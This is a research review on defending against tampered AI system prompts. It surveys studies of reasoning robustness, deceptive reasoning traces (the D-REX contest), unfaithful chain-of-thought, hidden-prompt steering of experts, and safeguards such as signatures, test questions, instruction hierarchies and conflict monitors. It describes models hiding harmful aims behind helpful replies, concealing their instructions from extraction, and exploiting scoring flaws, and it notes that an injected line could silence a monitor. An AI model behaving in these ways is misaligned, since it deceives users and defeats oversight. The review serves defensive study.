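Reasoning models are quite good at recovering from mistakes in their own reasoning, which makes their collapse under an altered prompt seem surprising. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning traces from nine open reasoning models, cut each trace off at one of five points, changed what the model had written so far, and let the same model continue. The problems came from mathematics, science and logic, and every model had solved all of them beforehand.

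Von Recum and colleagues changed the models' reasoning traces in seven ways. Some changes should have been harmless, such as rewording the reasoning or letting another model add a step. Others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The most adversarial changes added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The models continued each changed trace eight times, and the researchers counted a success if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The success rate was close to perfect in most cases, but it was lower for smaller models and for changes near the beginning of the trace.

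Recovery often started with an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Rewording the trace removed many of these expressions, and accuracy fell even though the content stayed the same. Noise and false steps increased expressions of doubt, but they could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Flawed examples in a system prompt usually consist of tidy, confident steps. A model that copied that style might check its work less, although nobody seems to have tested this.

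Because every model could already solve these problems, the results may not hold for harder ones. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in a correct solution, removed everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school-level word problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. It had originally solved 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% of the questions, respectively.

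The sets also differed in the kind of error inserted, so Jia and Mu compared one kind across tasks. Wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task, about 16 times the rate on the word problems. The 40.9% may be somewhat too high, because human reviewers judged that the model had ignored the false step in many of the doubtful cases. A small model with reasoning training carried fewer errors through to its answers than the two models without it.

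A model can largely ignore a false step when a task is easy for it, but on a hard task it relies more on what is already in the text. Flawed examples might therefore do more harm on hard tasks, which would fit their strong effect on vulnerability detection in the first version of the poisoning study.

An inserted error differs from an altered prompt mainly because it occurs only once. The question and the system prompt are still sound, so the model can check the false step against them. An altered prompt is part of the input for every later step, including the check.

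A toy calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that at each step, sound reasoning goes wrong with probability e, and faulty reasoning gets back on track with probability c. After a single inserted error in an otherwise sound setting, e is 0, and the chance that the reasoning is still faulty after n steps is

(1 − c)ⁿ.

If c is 0.3, this is about 3% after ten steps and practically zero after twenty. More reasoning helps. If an altered prompt keeps e above zero, the chance that the reasoning is faulty settles at

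e / (e + c),

however many steps the model takes. With both at 0.3, the reasoning is faulty half the time, and doubling its length changes nothing.

For accidental errors alone to produce Gemini-2.5-flash's 2% accuracy, e would have to be 49 times as large as c. A reasoning model that notices and fixes most isolated errors is unlikely to have a ratio that high, even with false examples in its prompt. This again suggests that the model was following the altered prompt rather than making accidental errors. If so, checking could even lower accuracy, because a model that had taken on the aim of answering wrongly might notice that its answer was right and change it. That would fit Gemini-2.5-flash's lower scores with thinking on than off, but confirming it would require the reasoning traces.

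## Whether the reasoning reveals the alteration

Asking a model to reason step by step could help a user even if it never corrects an answer, because someone who reads the steps might notice that the model is following a strange rule and stop trusting it. This depends on what the model writes and how much of it the user can see.

A reasoning model may give the user two texts to read, the reasoning trace and the explanation in the reply when the user asks for steps. A model instructed to conceal its aim can state the aim in the trace but leave it out of the reply. Asking for steps may then only give the user a tidier justification of a wrong answer.

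### What the steps can show

Examples with flawed reasoning should be the easiest alteration to catch, because the model copies the flaw into its steps. If a model uses the false decimal rule to compare 7.8 with 7.18, anyone who knows how decimals work will see the mistake.

Other flaws are harder to see. In the first version of the study by Li and colleagues, the altered examples for finding vulnerabilities checked only for weaknesses in how a program creates and destroys its variables. The altered examples for logic questions checked each part of a claim separately but not the connection between the parts. Every step in an answer that follows these examples can be true, so readers will notice the missing check only if they already know what the task requires.

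A model may also draw attention to the problem. The same version reports hesitation in large reasoning models, which would give a reader who saw it good reason to investigate. But the paper doesn't say how often this happened, and it reports hesitation only with flawed-reasoning examples. Hesitation is also a weak signal, since reasoning models often recheck their work on ordinary problems.

### Traces that state a concealed aim

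*D-REX* (Krishna, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest that collected clearer examples. Participants had to add text to a system prompt so that the model would pursue a harmful aim while appearing helpful. They could choose among seven models, whose names the organisers withheld, and seven scenarios. In one scenario, a history tutor answers most questions accurately but spreads doubt about well-documented events. In another, a telehealth assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The contest produced 8,162 samples over a few weeks, each with the altered prompt, a harmless user question, the reasoning trace and the reply.

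An attack succeeded only if the trace reflected the concealed aim and the reply still looked harmless. Four language models scored each exchange from 0 to 10 on several criteria, and Krishna and colleagues used the lowest of the four scores. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, first with prompts that participants wrote for the model being attacked and then with 500 prompts sampled at random from the whole contest.

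| Model | Prompts written for the model | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 28% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 22% |
| Grok 3 mini | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 42% |

These figures are success rates for attacks. Krishna and colleagues call D-REX a benchmark for detecting deceptive reasoning, but they don't report how often a reader or a program detected an alteration from the trace.

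Every successful attack includes a revealing trace, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have written one in at least 42% of its runs on the random sample. The other 58% could include refusals, openly harmful replies, and harmful replies with an innocent-looking trace. The last of these would be the worst for a user, but the contest counted it as a failed attack.

Even this minimum probably doesn't apply to ordinary alterations, because participants needed a revealing trace to succeed and wrote their prompts to produce one. One scenario required the model to spend most of its trace planning a catastrophe while giving helpful replies to questions about things like breakfast, so a revealing trace there only shows that the model followed instructions. The judging models were also given the altered prompt and a description of the concealed aim, which a user would not have. Two of the four judges, Claude 3.7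 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the models being tested.

Still, the published examples show that a trace can be explicit. When a user asked the history tutor about the attacks of 11 September 2001, the model wrote in its trace that it would introduce subtle doubt and use phrases such as "official story". The reply mixed accurate facts with those doubts. A reader would need to know the subject well to spot the problem from the reply alone, but could see it in the trace without any expertise.

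An example with a therapy assistant may be more useful to a tester. The altered prompt included an instruction to add harmful remarks to summaries of sessions with gay or lesbian clients. The summary for a client with a fear of dogs was sound, but the model's trace included a note that this client wasn't gay or lesbian, so the standard procedure would apply. That note exposed the condition. If an alteration affects only chosen questions, as in Pham and Le's experiments, reading the traces of unaffected answers might reveal it sooner than checking the answers would. One example can't show how often this would work.

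Asking the model about its instructions is less promising. The contest also scored models on keeping the altered text secret, and all seven did well. Grok, by contrast, told a user in May 2025 about the instruction it had received. However, the history tutor's trace showed the model deciding to hide its aim when someone tried to extract its prompt, so a user who asks a model about its instructions should read the trace as well as the reply.

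Longer reasoning probably does not make a concealed aim easier to see. Models that wrote longer traces had higher attack success rates, but Krishna and colleagues found no consistent trend when they sorted each model's attempts by trace length. This evidence is only indirect, since an attack could also fail for reasons unrelated to the trace.

### Influences that models leave out

Other experiments are less encouraging. In these, researchers change something in the prompt, pick out the cases where the model's answer changes with it, and check whether the reasoning mentions the cause. Reasoning that reflects what produced the answer is called "faithful". In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in worked examples so that the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they justified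 it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. This change resembles a system prompt alteration that works through examples, although the models had no built-in reasoning.

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested reasoning models by adding hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it in 39% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. With potentially harmful hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates fell to 29% and 20%. Disclosure was also less common on harder questions, which users would find hardest to check themselves.

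Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it left out the hint and 1,439 when it mentioned the hint. The Decoder reads this as a sign that models put effort into misleading justifications. A simpler explanation is that harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and less disclosure. Either way, a long and thorough explanation does not show that the model has mentioned everything that influenced it.

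Reading several traces improves the odds, at least in theory. If each affected answer had an independent 25% chance of disclosing the influence, a user who read ten of them would see at least one disclosure with a probability of

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

Disclosures are unlikely to be independent across traces, because models almost never mention certain influences. When models in the Anthropic study learned to exploit flaws in a scoring system, they disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. At a rate of 2%, the chance of seeing at least one disclosure in ten traces would be only 18%.

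The results of the contest and the hint experiments may be consistent with each other. A hint can sway an answer without telling the model to do anything. The contest's prompts contained explicit orders, and a model that reasons about how to carry out an order will often restate it. My guess is that contrary instructions therefore show up in traces more often than wrong-answer examples do. A tester could check this during the recovery test by measuring, for each alteration, the share of wrong answers whose trace mentions the altered text. The models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, so this would also provide rates for current models.

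### How people respond to one-sided reasoning

Even a revealing explanation helps only if the reader notices what is odd about it, and experts may not. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. They had to estimate the effect of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

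The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. For example, the analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent received these preferences through a hidden system prompt, along with instructions to stay honest, leave the data intact and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

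In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that analysts chose an option 86% of the time on average when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Chance alone would give 50%. Analysts who had already taken a side before the agent argued for one switched in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed with them and in 6% if it agreed, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

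The analysts' own accounts seldom showed this influence. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so the 86% does not measure how often experts accept errors, and analysts with no strong view lost little by going along with the agent. The researchers made the agent's preferences deliberately strong, as Obozrevatel notes, and everyday influence may be weaker. The effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069). KIberblick adds that the team registered its analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

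The agent argued honestly, which is worrying for anyone reading an assistant's steps. The hidden prompt affected only which side the agent took, so a reader looking for false steps would have found none. The same would apply to a prompt altered to favour one supplier.

An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues is closer to a harmful alteration, because some of its AI advisors had a hidden aim of promoting worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 people rated four options, one of which was best for the scenario, before and after consulting an advisor about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Advisors with the hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two versions of this advisor helpful,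 compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. The experiment varied the advisors' aims and tactics but not how much of their reasoning people could read, so a trace might have warned some participants.

### A procedure for reading the steps

The trial with analysts suggests that people easily take over an argument as they read it. A user who suspects an alteration should therefore decide what a sound answer needs before looking at the model's steps:

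1. Write down the method that the task calls for, or at least the points that a good answer has to cover.
2. Compare the model's method with these notes, looking for missing checks as well as false steps.
3. Mark any rule, number or preference that doesn't come from the question or from common knowledge.
4. Check that the final answer follows from the steps.
5. Ask the same question in a new conversation under a known system prompt.

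The pen problem, with its correct answer of 29, shows what each of these can catch.

| Steps | Final answer | How a reader could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 19 = 29 | 31 | The answer doesn't follow from the steps |
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 19 = 29, 29 × 2.1 = 60.9 | 60.9 | Nothing in the question calls for multiplying by 2.1 |
| 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 19 = 27 | 27 | The multiplication is wrong |

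The error in the last row looks like an ordinary slip, and it may be one. The reader can correct the answer but can't tell from one instance whether an altered prompt caused the error. The same error in several conversations would be more suspicious.

A reasoning trace can show that an instruction exists but not who wrote it. An unexplained rule in the trace isn't proof of an alteration, because developers put legitimate rules in system prompts too. For example, a maths tutor's trace might contain a note not to give the solution away, which could look suspicious to a student who has never seen the prompt.

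How much weight an odd line deserves depends on how likely an alteration was to begin with. Suppose that odd lines appear in 25% of traces under an altered prompt and in 2% under a sound one. If one assistant in 1,000 has an altered prompt, the probability that an odd line comes from an altered assistant is

(0.001 × 0.25) / (0.001 × 0.25 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 1.2%.

If the user already thinks an alteration is 50% likely, perhaps because several answers have turned out wrong, the same line raises the probability to about 93%. These numbers are only illustrative, but based on them, reading traces seems more useful for following up a suspicion than for routine checks.

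Asking the question again under a known prompt is the strongest check, because it doesn't depend on what the model discloses. A developer can use a saved copy of the original prompt, and an ordinary user can try the same model through another service or with a short system prompt of their own. Suppose the model gives the same answer nine times out of ten under the known prompt. If the suspect assistant's prompt had no effect on the answer, the assistant would give some other answer in three separate conversations in a row only once in 1,000 cases. The user should leave the first answer out of the new conversation, since earlier mistakes can mislead a model even under a sound prompt.

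A lasting difference shows only that the two set-ups differ in some way. The suspect assistant may use another version of the model, a search tool or a legitimate instruction that changes the answer. Agreement doesn't rule out an alteration either, because the alteration may affect other questions. Where several answers are defensible, as in the trial with analysts, the user would have to compare which side the assistant takes over many questions rather than check whether one answer is right.

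### When users see only a summary

Many products show users only a summary of the reasoning trace, or no trace at all. This weakens the procedure considerably, because the sign of an alteration is often a single phrase. In the history tutor's trace, one of the clearest signs was a reference to its "Core Directive". A summary could reduce that passage to a note that the model is planning an overview of the attacks, which would be accurate but would omit the sign.

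The hint experiments measured disclosure rates in the models' own reasoning, so those rates overstate how often someone who sees only a summary would learn of an influence. If a trace discloses an influence 25% of the time and the summary keeps half of those disclosures, the user sees a disclosure 12.5% of the time. The actual share kept will depend on how the provider produces its summaries. A summary that mentions nothing unusual is therefore very weak evidence that the system prompt is sound.

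The user can still compare the steps in the reply with the method the task calls for, and can ask the question again under a known prompt. If the developer or provider keeps the full trace, it is their job to look for a concealed aim in it, using either a human reader or an automated monitor.

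## Choosing safeguards

The safeguards someone can use depend on what they control. A user who suspects an altered system prompt controls only their own messages, while the developer controls the prompt and the provider controls the model and any standing instructions that take priority over the developer's. Which safeguards work also depends on who altered the prompt, since one that stops an intruder may not stop an employee with permission to edit it.

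| Who made the change | What it can get past | What can still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder on the developer's server | A hash stored on the same server | A signature made with a key kept elsewhere |
| A compromised library, or someone intercepting traffic | A check made before the text leaves the server | A check at the provider's end, or test questions sent through the live application |
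| An employee with editing rights | A signature that the employee can make alone | Approval by a second person, or test questions |
| The publisher of a ready-made assistant | Any comparison with the "original" prompt | An audit of the text, or a new prompt in its place |

### What a user can do

Where the task allows it, the best check is to verify the answer without the assistant. If an assistant says that 31 pens are left in the pen problem, adding back the 19 sold gives 50, but 4 boxes of 12 hold only 48. Users can check a program by running tests. They should write these themselves or get them from another source, because an assistant instructed to insert a bug could also write tests that miss it. The tests should include awkward inputs, such as an empty list or a value exactly at a limit, because subtle faults, like those McAllister and colleagues' altered agent was instructed to write,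 appear only on specific inputs.

This check catches wrong answers regardless of cause, so it can't show whether an error came from the prompt or from an ordinary mistake. It also doesn't work for recommendations, summaries and other tasks with no single right answer.

Asking the question again under a known system prompt, the last step in the procedure for reading the steps, covers more tasks. Using a model from another provider also guards against a fault in the first provider's standing text, but any difference in the answers could then come from the model instead of the system prompt. If two other services each answer correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. Their mistakes are probably related, because different models learn from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than the 1% suggests.

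A rerun only helps with the questions that the user repeats, so it makes sense to save reruns for answers where a mistake would have serious consequences.

Supplying the full correct method is the weakest of the user's options. It corrected decimal comparisons in the first version of the poisoning study, but it leaves a contrary instruction in place, and the user has to know the method already. It is most useful when the method is short and the work is long. Someone with 2,000 pairs of decimals to compare could state the rule, let the model do the work and then check 30 random pairs by hand. If the model were wrong on 10% of the pairs, the chance of finding at least one error would be

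1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

A user who confirms a problem should tell the developer and recheck the assistant's earlier answers, because the prompt may have been altered before those too.

### Signatures and hashes

Li and colleagues propose that developers use checksums or cryptographic signatures to verify a system prompt before an application goes live. A mismatch would raise an alarm or stop the application from loading the prompt. They did not test this or any of their other proposals. The only defence they tested, the Explicit Reminder, failed.

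A checksum, or hash, is a short string that software calculates from a text. With a standard cryptographic hash, changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. To check a prompt, the software calculates its hash again and compares it with the stored one. A match shows only that the text hasn't changed since someone stored the hash, so this check won't detect false examples that a publisher built into an assistant from the start.

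An intruder who can rewrite a prompt can probably also rewrite a hash stored beside it. A signature solves this problem. The developer signs the prompt with a private key kept off the server, and the server has only the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The intruder could still switch off the check, so running the check on a separate machine is safer.

The timing of the check also matters. A check before deployment catches edits to the stored file, but it can miss two of the routes that Li and colleagues describe. A compromised library that manages conversation history could change the prompt after the check, and someone intercepting the traffic could change it after it leaves the server. Checking closer to the model leaves fewer such gaps, so ideally the provider would verify the developer's signature when the prompt arrives.

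Many applications also insert the date, a customer's name or retrieved documents into the system prompt, so the full text can vary between requests. The developer can sign the fixed part, but an attacker could still attack through the inserted parts.

Hashes are also useful after an attack. If the application records the prompt's hash with every request, the developer can find which conversations used the altered prompt and correct those answers. Without that record, every answer given since the prompt was last known to be intact is suspect.

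### Reviewing and auditing the prompt

A signature doesn't stop someone who is allowed to sign, and the Grok incident of May 2025 suggests that an employee can also get round a review process. To enforce the review, a developer can use a signing service that signs a prompt only after a second person has approved it, and make the application refuse unsigned prompts. An employee acting alone would then need to find a flaw in the signing service. The second person should see exactly which words changed, because one new example in a long prompt is easy to miss.

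Li and colleagues also propose having a separate, trusted model audit each prompt before deployment, checking whether the answers in the examples are correct and the reasoning steps are sound. This should work well against wrong-answer examples, since the auditor can solve each problem and compare answers. Ideally, the auditor would solve each problem before seeing the supplied solution, because flawed reasoning in its input can mislead it.

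A later experiment shows that auditing can miss altered prompts. Pham and Le ran their conditionally altered prompts through several filters, including GPT-5 as a judge, GPT-5 as a grammar checker and Microsoft's Azure content filter. Each filter flagged fewer than 7% of them. By contrast, GPT-5 flagged about 81% of the prompts produced by ECLIPSE, an earlier method that adds conspicuous gibberish.

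Pham and Le's prompts share almost no wording with the question they target. Their odd features are mostly small spelling mistakes, which ordinary system prompts also contain, so a filter strict enough to catch these prompts would also reject many sound ones. The result shows that a clean audit can't rule out an alteration, but it doesn't count against auditing worked examples, where the auditor has specific answers to check.

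A developer could instead rewrite every third-party prompt in the hope of breaking any hidden alteration. Pham and Le had GPT-4o-mini rephrase and restructure their altered prompts. On two-option questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score for the attacker's false answer fell from 73.0 to 64.3. That score was 41.5 with the ordinary prompt, so the alteration kept about 72% of its effect. In free text, where the alteration had added little, rewriting brought the score back to the ordinary prompt's level, although Pham and Le count this result as evidence that the attack survived. A major drawback is that rewriting also cut the free-text score on other questions by almost half, much as correcting the grammar had.

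Detectors built for prompt injection are a poor substitute for either method. *PromptSleuth* (2025) tested eight existing defences against injected text. One, DataSentinel, flagged every harmless prompt and missed 28% of the malicious ones. The test didn't include altered system prompts, but a developer should measure both kinds of error before relying on a detector.

### Test questions with known answers

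Test questions check the assistant's behaviour rather than the text of its prompt, so they can catch an alteration no matter who made it. The developer should send them through the live application, as a user would, because a test that loads the prompt from a saved file would miss any change made afterwards.

A few questions are enough to detect a collapse like the one in the poisoning study. Suppose the developer draws five questions at random from a large set and raises an alarm if at least four answers are wrong. If the model's error rate is e and the errors are independent, the probability of an alarm is

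5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵.

Under the original prompt, Gemini-2.5-flash solved 93.2% of the MATH problems, so e is 0.068 and the probability of a false alarm is about one in 10,000. Under the contrary instruction, it solved 0.8%, so e is 0.992 and the alarm goes off 99.9% of the time. A developer who ran this test every hour would get about one false alarm a year.

The same rule works poorly against milder damage. With thinking off, Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 41.0% under flawed-reasoning examples, and a five-question test would detect that drop only 32% of the time. With 20 questions and an alarm at nine or more errors, the developer would detect it 93% of the time, with about one false alarm in 12,000 tests. The developer should therefore decide how large a loss the test has to detect before choosing the number of questions and the alarm threshold.

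Conditional alterations are much harder to catch. If an alteration affects a share of 1% of questions, the probability that n random questions include at least one affected question is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If the alteration affects one question in 100, the developer needs 299 test questions for a 95% chance of including at least one affected question. At ten questions a day, that would take a month. If the alteration affects only one question in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 questions.

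Even if the alteration causes an error on one of the 299 questions, the developer may not notice it. A model that is normally 93.2% accurate would get about 20 of them wrong without any alteration, so one more error would not stand out. The developer can reduce this problem by using only questions that the model has answered correctly many times under the original prompt, so that any error is worth investigating.

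Choosing test questions by what an attacker might want is usually more efficient. For a shopping assistant, these could compare a particular supplier with its rivals, and for a medical assistant, they could ask about doses. The questions should also look like ordinary messages from ordinary accounts, since an altered prompt could include an instruction to answer correctly whenever a message looks like a test.

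### Provider rules above the developer's prompt

In OpenAI's scheme, the provider's system message outranks the developer's, so a provider can set rules that an altered developer message can't lawfully override. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact version of the ranking. (This Guo works at OpenAI and is not the co-author of the poisoning study.) Start with the set B₀ of all possible replies. Then take the roles in order, from the system message down, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. At each role,

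Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any replies remain, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each role can therefore narrow the choice of replies, but the model ignores an instruction that would leave no reply at all.

Suppose an altered developer message tells the model to answer falsely, and the user asks for the right answer to the pen problem. No reply can satisfy both. If the system message has no relevant rule, the model should follow the developer message and ignore the user's request, so it might answer 31. If the system message forbids giving users deliberately false answers, the developer's order conflicts with that rule, and the model should ignore the order instead. The user's request is compatible with the rule, so the model should answer 29.

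Models don't apply the rule perfectly. When system and developer messages conflicted, GPT-5-mini followed the higher-ranked instruction about 86% of the time. The test conversations came from people trying to break earlier OpenAI models, so the rate might be different for conflicts over false answers.

A rule against deliberate falsehood is also less effective against flawed examples. The false decimal rule contains no instruction to deceive, so a model that has adopted it may give the wrong answer without openly violating the provider's rule. If a provider has only one system level and lets developers write all of it, the provider has no higher message in which to put such a rule and would have to train the model to follow it.

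### Training models to follow the order

Providers also train models to follow the order of precedence more reliably. In IH-Challenge, each training task starts with a higher-ranked message that sets a simple rule, such as writing valid JSON (a standard data format) or never revealing a PIN. A second model, with no safety restrictions, writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model being trained break the rule. It tries several versions, revising them based on the results. A short program then checks the trained model's reply, and the training rewards that model if it followed the rule.

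Guo and colleagues kept the rules simple so that a failure would reflect how the model handled the conflict rather than the task's difficulty. They also included harmless requests that only look forbidden, because a model could otherwise earn its reward by refusing everything. Without these requests, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7% instead of 94.1%, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

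The training raised GPT-5-mini's average robustness over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also recruited 127 people to attack the models and offered them cash bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

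All these attacks came from lower-ranked messages. In OpenAI's published results, the score for following the developer over the user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while the score for following the system message over the developer stayed at 0.86. If someone alters the developer's message, the first change works against the user, because the model would depart from the altered instructions in only 5% of conflicts instead of 17%, leaving the user fewer chances to override them. The provider's rules could help, but the model follows them over the developer's instructions no more often than before.

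This is an inference, because Guo and colleagues did not alter any higher-ranked message. The training might make little difference for plain questions. In the poisoning study, a contrary instruction had already reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy on MATH to 3.0%, leaving little room for a further drop. The risk is greater for countermeasures that openly conflict with the altered text, such as a user's reminder.

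Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to reason about conflicts between the system prompt and the user's request before answering. Their dataset, VerIH, has 7,192 tasks. In each, the system prompt sets a requirement that a program can check, such as highlighting at least eight sections. For half of the tasks, another model rewrote the user's request to conflict with the system prompt, for example by asking for no special formatting. The researchers also used a prompt called SysHint to instruct the models to reason about how the two messages relate and to give priority to the system prompt.

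The table shows how well models handled conflicts in IHEval, a separate benchmark, where a higher score means closer adherence to the higher-ranked instruction.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning and SysHint | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
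| Qwen3.6-35B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

Training helped every model, although Qwen3.6-35B had little left to gain once it had the SysHint prompt. Turning reasoning on was enough to raise every model's score, by 4 to 28 points. That is an improvement when the system prompt is sound, but when someone has altered it, the same tendency would lead a reasoning model to side with the altered text more often. This fits with Gemini-2.5-flash scoring lower with thinking on than off, but it can't fully explain those scores, because the plain maths questions in that experiment didn't openly conflict with the system prompt.

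Zheng and colleagues also tested safety by adding rules to the system prompt, such as a ban on answering questions about building bombs. With these rules and the SysHint prompt, Qwen3-8B complied with 64.1% of a set of disguised harmful requests before training and 41.3% after it. They present it as an advantage that a developer can change a model's behaviour just by updating the system prompt, but an intruder with access to the prompt could do the same and delete the safety rules.

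*Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends this kind of training to images, where a conflicting instruction may appear in a picture or be split between the picture and the text. That should help against a hostile image, but it doesn't address what a model should do when the highest-ranked text is itself hostile.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Some researchers have used reasoning to defend against prompt injection, which may make the user's hope seem better founded than it is. Zheng and colleagues compared five models with reasoning on and off on TensorTrust, a set of attacks in which a user's message tries to override the system prompt. Turning reasoning on lowered the attacks' success rate by 18 to 21 percentage points in all five models. For Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 71.6% to 51.3%.

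Reasoning helped against some attacks, but all five models complied with more of the disguised harmful requests when it was on, by between 2.5 and 26 points. The largest rise was for Qwen3.6-35B, which had also refused many harmless requests without reasoning, so part of that rise may reflect fewer refusals overall.

Longer reasoning didn't add to the gains either. When the trained Qwen3-8B was about to stop reasoning, Zheng and colleagues inserted the word "wait" up to twice to make it continue. The replies became longer, but IHEval scores did not rise significantly. They suggest that the model already paused and rechecked its work often enough.

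None of this tested an altered system prompt. In TensorTrust, the system prompt is the text to protect, and a model succeeds by following it. *RedVisor* (2026), another reasoning-based defence, has a similar gap. It inspects the user's query and any reference documents. Before the model answers, it quotes suspicious passages and explains what is wrong with them. The inspection instructions cover five kinds of attack, such as commands hidden in documents, but don't list the system prompt as a text to inspect.

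Other defences have models reason from safety principles learned in training. Zheng and colleagues criticise these defences because changing the principles requires retraining. That inflexibility could help against an altered system prompt, since editing the prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training. But the principles mostly concern dangerous content, and a wrong answer to a maths problem wouldn't violate them.

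### Monitors that check for conflicts

A provider or developer can also have a model check for violations while an application is running. Kariyappa and Suh tested two such monitors, both of which use the same model as the assistant. The input monitor runs alongside the assistant and checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If it finds a conflict, the software discards the reply in progress, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor checks the finished draft against the higher-ranked instructions and has the model revise it if necessary.

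The output monitor reduced violations of formatting and wording rules by 81 to 99% on Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The monitors were less effective against attackers who revised their messages after each failure. On GPT-5.3, the input monitor cut successful attacks by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. On Gemma-4-31B, the input monitor added 17% to the median response time and the output monitor added 48%.

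The rate of false warnings varied widely between models. On harmless requests about form, the input monitor gave an unnecessary warning in 0.2% of cases with Gemma-4-31B, 2.4% with GPT-5.3 and 12.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the safety tests, the output monitor gave unnecessary warnings in 20.8% of harmless cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Both monitors use the system prompt as their standard, so they can do harm when someone has altered it. Suppose the altered prompt calls for false answers, the user asks for the right one, and the model happens to give the correct answer to the pen problem, 29. The output monitor would classify this as a violation and have the model replace it with a wrong answer.

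The input monitor could be more useful as an alarm. For each conflict, it produces a short record of the two instructions and which one takes precedence. If the software sent this record to a person, they could easily spot an order to give false answers. Li and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, in which the model recognises such a contradiction, refuses to answer and alerts the developer. The input monitor detected at least 98% of the conflicts over form, so detection seems feasible.

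An ordinary question would not trigger the alarm, since it doesn't contradict the altered prompt. The developer would have to send test messages that contradict it, such as "Give the correct answer to this problem", and compare the records with those produced under the original prompt. This test would probably miss flawed examples in the prompt, since they contain no instruction for the message to contradict.

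The input monitor also works within the same conversation as the assistant, so an intruder could add a line to the system prompt telling the monitor to report no conflicts. A monitor that runs separately and receives the conversation as quoted material would be harder to silence. The output monitor in Guo and colleagues' experiments already works this way. However, its instructions include a rule that the later of two instructions with equal rank replaces the earlier. A developer who adapts this monitor to look for alterations should remove that rule, because it favours any contrary instruction an intruder adds to the end of the original prompt.
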